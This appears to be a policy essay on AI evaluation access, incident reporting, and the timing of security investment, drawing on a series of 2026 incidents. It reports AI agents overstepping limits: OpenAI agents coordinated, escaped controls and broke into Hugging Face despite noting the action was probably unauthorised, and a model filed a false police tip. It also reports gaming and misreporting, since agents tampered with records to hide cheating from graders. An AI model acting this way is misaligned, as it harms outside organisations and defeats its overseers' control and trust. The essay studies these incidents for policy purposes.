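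Good test results can't show that no attack will ever succeed, but they are still useful. A model that withstands six months of attacks by skilled testers is probably safer than one that fails on the first day, especially if the testers had full access and could publish whatever they found.

A bad result is in principle stronger evidence than a good one, because it shows that something went wrong at least once. But somebody still has to repeat the test, find the cause and check the repair, which requires continued access. If the company ends that access after a bad result, the evaluator has only one result from an old model, and the company can say it has since fixed the problem.

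All four companies gave the GAO roughly the same reply, that their products had improved since the spring. OpenAI said its newer model refused more of the same requests, but nobody outside the company had verified this. No company could forbid the GAO's test, because it used ordinary accounts, but the GAO had no way to inspect the new safeguards from inside.

A company's power to end access can also influence what evaluators report. An evaluator that hopes to return next year may describe a dangerous failure as an "area for improvement", and outsiders cannot tell whether the problem is small or the evaluator is being cautious. A contract could reduce this pressure by guaranteeing access for a fixed period, letting the evaluator publish everything except dangerous details and trade secrets without the company's approval, and giving it the right to repeat a failed test after the company fixes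 the problem. The company could still refuse to renew the contract, so a legal duty to admit evaluators would be more reliable.

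## Readiness for incidents: the cases of 2026

Evaluators will miss some faults, however good their access. Once an AI system has broken into somebody's computers, the outcome depends on readiness, meaning the people, powers and plans already in place. A response has five steps: detecting the incident, reporting it to the people who need to know, deciding what to do, containing the damage, and learning enough to prevent a repeat.

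In the United States, the company that runs the model currently handles most of the response to an incident. Its monitoring detects the incident, unless the victim notices first. The company chooses whom to tell, because there is no general federal law on reporting AI incidents. It also decides whether to switch the model off, unless the White House intervenes, as it did in June. If someone has stolen the weights, nobody can switch off the thief's copy. The company contains the damage on its own servers, and the victim has to clean up the rest.

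Learning is the step that involves the most outsiders. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority, from information sharing, which goes on all the time between companies, researchers and governments. There are also public registers, but they can list only what somebody has already made public. One of them, kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), includes the entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

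### How long the companies took

| Case | Event | Company found it | Affected party learned of the company's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July |
| Gemini breach (Google) | May | By September | Google confirmed it in September |
| Medicare portal, Australia (OpenAI) | 18 June | August | 10 September |
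| Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |

OpenAI's agents coordinated with each other without permission and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for help with their test. METR investigated with Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

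OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. According to its technical report, an internal team saw in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to the test but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

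Detection had therefore worked at least three times before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant, so they treated the problem as a software flaw.

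Hugging Face found the intruder first. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company cut off access on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. It had already reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Another alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July. The next day the two companies compared their investigations and saw the same stolen credentials in both. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

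OpenAI reported that all work with that family of models was shut down by 23 July, but containment took longer. It stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version that was still running. To contain a model quickly, a company has to know where every copy is, which is also the first thing it needs to know to protect the weights from theft.

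OpenAI also delayed its largest reinforcement learning runs, and it paused training and evaluation again in September after further incidents. It has since written stricter rules for its staff. Its monitors should notify them within 30 minutes of a worrying action. If the staff on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the work. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company improved its monitors with this incident in mind, so they may do less well on a different one.

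OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own records. It began on 23 July and suspended all cyber evaluations that day, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. By 24 July it had found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during hacking tests. It published them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026), and might never have found out without the review.

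Anthropic's search is good evidence that sharing information is valuable. Anthropic had held the relevant records for up to three and a half months, and it found all three cases in two days once another company's announcement gave it a reason to look. If OpenAI had told its competitors in late May what its agents were doing, Anthropic might have found its April case two months earlier.

Google took roughly four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The writer, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts about 30 cases of unauthorised actions during training or testing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. His own tally is more than 80. His company presumably gains from concern about such incidents, and the higher figure is only his,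 but even 30 is far more than anyone knew about in June.

### Faulty tests or a wider danger?

The case for blaming the tests is strongest for Anthropic. A misunderstanding with an outside partner left its test machines connected to the live internet, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. A model that attacks a target it was told is fictional is doing roughly what its testers asked. The cases were also rare. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, notes that Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed.

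OpenAI's test had faults too. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company had trained agents to be persistent, given them problems that may have had no solution, and switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have. A Hugging Face employee who helped to write its report on the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

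But OpenAI's agents got out by finding flaws in the controls that nobody had known about, not because of a wrong setting. Some of them noted in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, but the group carried on. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating had become more common during training, partly because agents were rewarded when they cheated successfully. Better network settings would not remove this learned behaviour.

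The faulty test gave Anthropic's three models the opportunity to breach real companies, but what they did with it also depended on the model. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the three reacted differently once there was evidence that their targets were real.

In the Philadelphia case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a police form with an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions forbade logging in and buying things but not submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police's spam filter caught the tip. The case suggests careless instructions more than a dangerous model, but it also shows that an agent can bother strangers without being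 good at hacking.

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to the products that customers use. OpenAI measured how readily its models attack surrounding systems during this test. According to its technical report, the rate can drop more than a hundredfold when the models run with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. As an invented example, if agents without safeguards did this in 5 per cent of runs, a hundredfold drop would leave 0.05 per cent, or 500 cases in a million runs. The true number would probably be much smaller, though not zero, because most runs are nothing like a hacking test.

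The Anthropic cases are therefore mainly evidence of poorly run tests, and the OpenAI case is fairly strong evidence of a wider danger wherever companies let capable agents work with few restrictions. The growing number of cases is weaker evidence, since the companies began searching their records only in July.

### Eighty-four days

In the Medicare case, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Services Australia, the agency that administers the country's public health insurance. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent gained access.

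If OpenAI discovered the incident on 1 August, it took 44 days to notice and another 40 to tell the government. If it discovered the incident on 31 August, it took 74 days to notice and another 10 to tell the government. Either way, more than half of the delay came before anyone at the company knew. The Philadelphia case is similar, with 72 days before discovery and nine afterwards. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the police department called the delay "unacceptable".

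Three sets of rules give companies a deadline for reporting serious AI incidents, and in each the time starts to run only when the company knows certain facts. The dates below assume that the rule covers the case, and that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and of the Medicare case in August.

| Rule | Deadline | Clock starts when the company | Hugging Face report due | Medicare report due |
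|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | discovers the incident | 4 August | 16 August to 15 September |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | determines that an incident occurred | 23 July | 4 August to 3 September |
| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | becomes aware of its model's involvement | 25 July | 6 August to 5 September |

On 21 July, OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, within all three deadlines. Its notice to Australia on 10 September would have been too late under New York's rule and the EU code, no matter when in August OpenAI made the discovery. It would have been too late under California's rule only if OpenAI had made the discovery before 26 August.

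SB 53 probably didn't cover either case. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes tampered with their records to hide cheating from the automatic grader, but it saw little sign of attempts to fool human reviewers. It is debatable whether this tampering counts as deceiving the developer under the law.

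The RAISE Act, which is modelled on California's law, was not yet in force, so it applied to neither case. The EU code fits best because it treats cyberattacks as serious incidents even if nobody gets hurt. OpenAI could reply that European law covers only models on the European market and that an internal research model was mainly responsible. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did not keep for internal research, also took part in the Hugging Face attack. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could add that the victim was in Australia.

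None of the three rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia, because the reports go to authorities in California, New York and Brussels. Ordinary data-breach laws mostly require whoever holds the data to report a breach, but a victim that hasn't noticed a break-in can't report it.

The rules also give a company little reason to check its records for incidents, because the reporting period starts when the company discovers one. Checking every day would start that period within a day of an incident, so a company can delay reporting, perhaps indefinitely, by not checking. Legislators could fix this by requiring companies to review the records of agents with internet access within, say, two weeks, and to notify victims directly. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to find the Medicare case by 2 July. The review would cost money, although AI models can do much of the reading, as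 OpenAI's monitors already do.

Another remedy is to report problems before they harm outsiders. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that get past the operator's controls, and a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become one. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* expects courts and insurers to use the practices as a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably.

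The activity OpenAI saw on 5 July fits the definition of a control incident because agents had taken over an internal system against the company's restrictions. A report that day would have come six days before the break-in at Hugging Face. The government might not have done anything useful with it, but writing it would have forced somebody at OpenAI to put the separate warnings together.

The definition excludes actions that an outsider has tricked an agent into, because the agencies count these as instructed. TechRadar's contributor objects to this. He also points out that the document is written mainly for organisations that train or test agents, while none of the known victims was doing either. He is partly right, since the practices offer little help to a police department or health agency that wants to detect a stray agent itself, although they do call for companies to notify victims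 and share timelines and transcripts with them.

According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats in Congress plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and a group of business leaders has called for mandatory reporting.

### The encryption warning

On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that AI companies had made discoveries that weaken some encryption in use today. Nobody has reported any damage, so the case is a chance to see how companies and governments respond when they have time.

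The companies had told the US government privately, on a date that neither has published. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that an official declined to name the companies. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, also got advance notice. Its head, Matthew Prince, wrote: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." The public learned of the weakness without being told what it is.

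The NSA told operators of military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses methods designed to resist quantum computers. Such computers would solve certain problems far faster than ordinary ones, but nobody has yet built one powerful enough to break today's encryption. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported the advice in a joint statement, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* and other outlets.

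The NSA spoke of a "significant threat", which seemed to contradict its joint statement with CISA and the White House's cyber office that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* quotes Steve Povolny of the security firm Exabeam, who thinks the two statements are "answering different questions". One is about whether anyone can read well-protected messages today, and the other is about whether anyone can store them now and read them later.

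Suppose a hospital sends a patient's record over the internet in 2027, and the encryption holds until 2037. A spy who stored the message can then read it. If the hospital upgrades its encryption in 2031, it protects the records it sends from then on, but not the four years of messages the spy has already collected. This doesn't matter for a restaurant booking, which nobody cares about ten years later, but it matters a lot for a medical history or the name of an intelligence source. The threat can therefore be significant for data that must stay secret for years, even if nobody can break the encryption this year.

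Containment is slow because organisations have to find and replace old encryption in a huge number of systems. IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'* reports that Cloudflare, which started preparing in 2019, has moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027. Even on the earlier deadline, a company that specialises in this will have taken eight years. Cyber officials in the United States and elsewhere are aiming for 2031. A White House order from June gives American agencies until 2035, with earlier dates for the most important systems, according to Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat*.

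Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published a separate finding about mathematical problems that some of the new methods rely on. The company said the finding had no practical consequences for today's systems, and an American official said the NSA's warning was about something else. The finding is still a reason to install systems that let an organisation replace the method again without rebuilding everything.

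The response looks better than the response to most of the summer's incidents. The companies reported their findings although no law required it, the agencies gave specific advice, and competitors agreed on a joint statement. The NSA had also done some of the preparation by announcing measures for the same upgrade on 1 October (NSA, 2026). But reporting a mathematical discovery makes a company look clever and responsible, so these reports are little evidence that companies will volunteer ones that make them look careless, such as a report that their agent broke into a health agency.

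A method for breaking encryption could also leak easily, because it is an algorithmic insight that may take up only a few pages. Some of the companies that made the discoveries may not be able to stop state hackers. If a foreign agency stole the method, the threat could become immediate for everyone who hasn't yet upgraded their encryption.

### Proposals for the next incident

Rebecca Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, wants an AI threat fusion centre, where government and companies would pool what they know. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes the dispute over Anthropic's models in June as a "pickup game" in which the two sides invented the rules as they went along. She expects the next dispute to be about biology, where companies and agencies have no established way to share information and much of what the government knows is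 highly classified.

A fusion centre might have saved investigators a few days in July. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, and OpenAI had known since 5 July that its agents were misbehaving. An analyst with both reports could have matched them at once, although the attack was over by then. A fusion centre would help more by warning other companies, or by telling a developer that a foreign group is trying to misuse its model to develop a weapon.

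The record of earlier fusion centres is a reason for caution. American states set up dozens of them after the attacks of September 2001, and a Senate investigation in 2012 found that they had produced little useful intelligence on terrorism. A centre for AI would also attract hackers, and Hersman herself thinks trust between the government and the companies is running low. The October practices already ask companies to report incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA. A new centre won't help if companies don't send these reports, and the government will learn from any it receives what a larger centre should look like.

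OpenAI puts more weight on helping defenders. In June it asked for a government-wide resilience plan, and after the attack it advised organisations to use their own AI agents to attack their systems continuously, so that they find the gaps before attackers do. OpenAI sells such agents, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. The advice is sensible for a bank with a large security team, but a small hospital may learn about a hundred gaps and have one person to close them, so it needs help with repairs more than with finding faults.

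Some incidents will cross borders, and in September the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Hugging Face did not know for several days who had attacked it. If the victim had been a Chinese power company and the evidence had pointed to servers in America, Chinese officials might have concluded that the American government was responsible. A channel would let the United States explain that a test had gone wrong, but only if the company running the test had already told the American government, and the explanation would help only if Chinese officials believed it. Both governments would also have to be willing to use the channel in a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

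Governments can find many of these problems by rehearsing. In 2024 CISA ran a first exercise with companies, a four-hour simulation of a cyberattack involving an AI system (SecurityWeek, *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*). The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for official incident response plans to include AI (Raunak and Cihon 2026, *AI Incident Management*). In October 2026 the security chiefs of federal agencies were preparing their second government-wide exercise (MeriTalk, *Federal CISO*). NIST also plans exercises, along with a new version of its main guide to incident response (MeriTalk, *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*).

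NIST's workshop in May identified problems that such exercises could test. An agent may work through many connected services at once, so disconnecting one computer may not stop it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce what a model did, because it can respond differently the next time.

In the Hugging Face case, the most important decision fell to the staff on call at OpenAI on 27 June, who saw agents behaving strangely and let the test continue. A useful exercise would give the same evidence to on-call staff at each frontier company, without telling them what happened next, and record how many stop the test and how long they take. This would be more useful than an exercise for agencies' security chiefs, which can show whether they know whom to call but doesn't test the decision to stop.

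## How urgent the investment is

People who call investment in AI security and state capacity urgent can mean that the danger is near, that the remedy takes a long time to put in place, or that delay rules out some options. Evidence for one of these claims often does not support the others.

In September 2026 Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. RAND estimates that defences against the strongest states might take about five years to put in place, which could be true even if the danger were decades away. Delay can also make some defences much harder to add, for example if a company finishes a data centre without shielded walls.

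The three claims can also call for different actions. If Amodei is right about the date, the danger will arrive between March and September 2027, and a secure site that takes three years to build won't be ready in time even if work starts now. A near danger is therefore a reason to take quick measures, and perhaps to slow AI development. The case for long building projects depends more on how long they take to complete and on uncertainty about when they will be needed.

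### An invented timetable

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company will first need strong protection at the end of 2027 (a 30 per cent chance), 2030 (30 per cent) or 2040 (40 per cent), and that building it takes three years. If the company starts at the end of 2026, it finishes at the end of 2029, two years late in the first case and early enough in the others, so it spends an average of 0.6 years unprotected (30 per cent of two years). If it starts at the end of 2028, it finishes four years late in the first case and one year late in the second, for an average of 1.5 years.

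Waiting two years therefore adds 0.9 expected years without protection. Waiting is worthwhile only if it saves the company more than the harm it would expect from those 0.9 years. Different forecasts or building times would change the 0.9 figure.

| Chance that the need begins at the end of 2027 / 2030 / 2040 | Building time | Unprotected years if work starts at the end of 2026 | Unprotected years if work starts at the end of 2028 | Added by waiting |
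|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 30% / 40% | 3 years | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 30% / 30% / 40% | 1 year | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0% / 30% / 70% | 5 years | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0% / 30% / 70% | 3 years | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0% / 30% / 70% | 1 year | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0% / 0% / 100% | 3 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose also that waiting saves $5 billion, because designs improve in the meantime, and that each unprotected year does $10 billion of harm on average. With the original numbers, waiting adds $9 billion in expected harm, which is more than it saves, so the company should start now. Someone who rules out 2027 and thinks 2040 more likely than 2030 should still start now if building takes five years, because waiting would add $6 billion in expected harm. If building takes three years, waiting adds only $3 billion and is the better choice. So when a remedy takes a long time to build, even someone who doubts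 that the danger is near can have reason to start now, but only if they think there is a fair chance that the danger arrives before a delayed project would be finished.

The example treats all unprotected years as equally bad, but a theft in 2031 might do much more harm than one in 2028 because the models would be more capable. It also ignores the benefit of waiting until the end of 2028, when a company will know whether the early danger came and might avoid an expensive mistake.

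A company can get much of that benefit without the delay. Suppose design, prototypes and vetting take the first two of the three years and cost a tenth of the total. The company can start on these now and decide at the end of 2028 whether to spend the rest. If it goes ahead, it still finishes at the end of 2029. This is the reasoning behind IFP's call for "optionality". The approach works only to the extent that the slow steps are also cheap, which is truer of designing a secure site than of building it.

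### What the forecasts are about

The best-known AI forecasts are about capabilities, and none includes a date for when a company will first need protection against a state.

In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent around the end of that year. The group presented this as one plausible course of events, and some members expected the same steps to happen later. In April 2026, the group estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete was doubling every four to four and a half months. Forecasts based on that trend depend on it continuing and on success at such tasks carrying over to real research.

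The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and, separately, superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of prediction. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Under the survey's demanding definition, the AI must be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the experts gave a median chance of 80 per cent. Together, the experts' figures imply very roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

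These two forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest. A model could be extremely good at finding software flaws, and well worth stealing, years before any AI is a better lawyer than 90% of lawyers. A median of 2050 also leaves the chance of an early arrival largely undetermined, and in the example a two-year wait does harm only if the need begins before the end of 2031.

### METR's report on Anthropic

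The most important recent evidence concerns AI that speeds up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, so without AI the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

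METR also said the estimate may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers well-specified tasks whose results are easy to check, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. It said the estimate could instead be too low if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the investigation.

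Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls, where users of its best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR gave these answers very little weight. In May, METR (2026) had already objected to a staff survey that Anthropic relied on in a risk report, because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. Both figures can still be roughly right. If researchers spend half their time coding and half waiting for experiments, and AI makes only the coding 12 times as fast, they finish their work 1.85 times as fast overall.

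Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and risked giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. That concern is reasonable. METR takes no payment from the companies it works with, which helps, although Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that the companies give it free use of their models. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement to an uncomfortable degree.

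OpenAI's own measurements, reported in *Research acceleration* (2026), support the same conclusion. From March to October 2026, the share of two- to four-hour research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent. Success varied widely by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. People remained central to the research at both companies.

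The main dispute is how far this trend will go. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human help, less than a year away. He also points out that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That forecast proved too low, which is weak evidence that others are too, but still a reason to give early dates somewhat more weight.

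Others see AI assistance in research as just an extension of ordinary software tools. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025, presents both this view and the expectation of rapid acceleration. Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. An invention like that may speed up progress only temporarily, whereas AI that improves AI research could keep accelerating it.

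METR's estimate matters for the invented timetable because a faster pace brings every date closer. Suppose a forecaster expected a dangerous model at the end of 2030, based on the old pace. At twice that pace, the remaining four years of progress take two, so the model arrives at the end of 2028. At 1.3 times the old pace it arrives in early 2030, and at three times in spring 2028. If all three dates in the original example are half as far away, waiting two years adds 1.2 unprotected years instead of 0.9. These adjustments apply only if the forecaster hadn't already accounted for the speed-up. AI may also help companies design their defences faster, though it will do less to speed up construction work and background checks.

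### The case for acting at once

In its October blueprint, OpenAI argues that delay closes options, because the present is a "defender's window" when AI can give defenders an advantage over attackers. The window may be short. OpenAI described the hacking abilities of recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, as only a few months behind the frontier, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). If attackers get a comparable model after four months and a hospital needs six months to repair its systems, the hospital is exposed for two months. Each month of delay in starting repairs adds another month of exposure. The next model opens a new window, but attackers may have used the old weaknesses by then.

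More than 100 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Citi and General Motors, have signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Many signatories sell security products or AI and would gain from higher spending, but the banks and carmakers would have to pay for much of it, so their support is better evidence that the spending is needed.

The political opportunity may also be brief. In late 2025 the policy writers Dean Ball and Anton Leicht urged people concerned about AI safety to make a deal quickly, accepting that Congress would override many state AI laws in return for federal rules on frontier AI. They expected child safety and jobs to draw attention away from frontier risks, and the industry's political spending to weaken the safety advocates' position further. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* responded that voters already wanted AI regulated and that the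 advocates could hold out for better terms.

A year later, the reply seems to have held up better than the warning. According to Wiblin, four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and Congress has become more open to action since the November elections. But advocates still have not won a federal law, and Wiblin expects that only another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face attack will overcome Trump's opposition. He wants people to draft good laws now, while they have time to think, because a government that starts drafting in the week after a disaster will probably do it badly.

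### AI as a normal technology

The best-developed argument against hurrying comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that compares AI to electricity. Factories had electric motors for decades before productivity rose much, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course, which would give society decades to adapt. Researchers may invent new methods quickly, but companies still have to turn them into reliable products, and customers have to learn to use them. People are especially slow to hand over decisions in work where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine.

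They also question policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Such policies are hard to enforce, and if one fails, a society that relied on it has no other defences ready. They prefer resilience, which means making harm less likely to spread and easier to recover from. For example, a request for a model to write an email often contains too little information to show whether the email is part of a fraud, so they would rely more on email filters and banks to stop fraud. They fear that drastic measures against superintelligence would do damage if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

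Even if a company protects its model weights perfectly, a competitor may publish an equally capable model six months later, which is a good argument against relying on weight security alone. A hospital that has repaired its software by then is safer regardless of where the attacker's model came from.

The argument is a weaker reason to delay securing the weights. Slow adoption delays most of AI's benefits, as well as harms that depend on millions of people using it. But a spy agency can use a stolen model without waiting for anyone else to adopt it, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before most organisations had changed how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that defenders adopt AI too, and have often gained more than attackers from automated tools for finding flaws. That may hold for a large software company, but a small hospital is likely to adopt AI as slowly as they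 predict.

In the meantime, they want governments to gain technical expertise, companies to report incidents and researchers to have legal protection, and some of that takes years. Their view therefore conflicts much more with Aschenbrenner's crash programme than with IFP's plan to expand the government's testing centre.

### Fixing rules too early

Acting early can also close off options. If Congress had written RAND's 2024 lists into law, the law would have required companies to defend mainly against human thieves and would have been little help when AI agents started to break out. Companies might then have spent their security budgets on compliance and neglected the new danger. Engineers still disagree about basic features of the highest security level, such as how fast data may leave the room that holds the weights, so legally requiring companies to build facilities to one design could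 be an expensive mistake.

A hasty law can also produce paperwork that has little connection to how companies operate. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 but uses its Responsible Scaling Policy for its real decisions. He doubts that anyone knows how to specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't manipulate.

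OpenAI replies that governments should establish the safeguards people already agree on and strengthen them as they learn more. This works well for requirements that are easy to change, such as limits on who can copy the weights, but less well for those that involve buildings and chips. Legislators also often leave old rules in place when the reasons for them no longer apply. A law could require a review every two years, or let the requirement expire unless the regulator renews it.

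The Trump administration opposes binding rules for a different reason. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also disagreed with Amodei's call to slow down, though his company sells the chips used in the AI race. If America leads by only some months, a rule that delays its companies by a few months could give China the lead.

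The administration could also argue that voluntary promises work faster than laws. The companies that signed the White House accord are supposed to have auditors by the end of December 2026, while the main duties in the SAFE draft could hardly start before July 2028. The Indian Express quotes Amodei himself as saying that companies should set standards together in the meantime because "passing laws can take time". But a company can drop a promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Voluntary measures are therefore a good start but too unreliable to depend on for years. The administration also opposes rules more than it opposes spending, since it asked Congress for $27 million for the testing centre in 2027.

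### Slowing development until protection catches up

If the danger is close and the remedy is slow, a third option is to delay the danger. Amodei now argues for this, though he saw little sense in it in 2023. Models then could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so researchers would not have known what to do with the extra time. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn from them how alignment succeeds and fails, and that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

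Besides embedded evaluators, Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and he wants governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult, so would need government support. In November, he added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that American law should include "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely.

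In the original timetable, delaying the danger by a year does as much good as having started a year earlier. If the earliest possible date for the danger moves from the end of 2027 to the end of 2028, a company that starts now can expect 0.3 unprotected years instead of 0.6, and a second year of delay reduces that to zero. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model would shorten the expected unprotected time by less than two weeks. A slowdown also gives every defence more time, including those that nobody has thought of yet.

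Slowing AI development also sacrifices much more than building a prototype does, because everyone waits longer for new medicines and other benefits, which Amodei himself expects to be enormous. If protection isn't needed until 2040, slowing down now doesn't make us any better prepared, because the defences would have been ready by then anyway. A company that slows down alone has no dangerous new model for a spy to steal, but the spy can steal one from a competitor that carried on. Most supporters therefore want companies to slow down together.

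Mowshowitz thinks Amodei's proposals are too weak. He objects that Amodei doesn't explain his claim that AI can be built safely, and that audits and evaluators achieve little unless somebody can act on their findings. Wiblin also wants to go further. He would slow the race while models are around human level, so that companies can examine the models before they can hide their aims.

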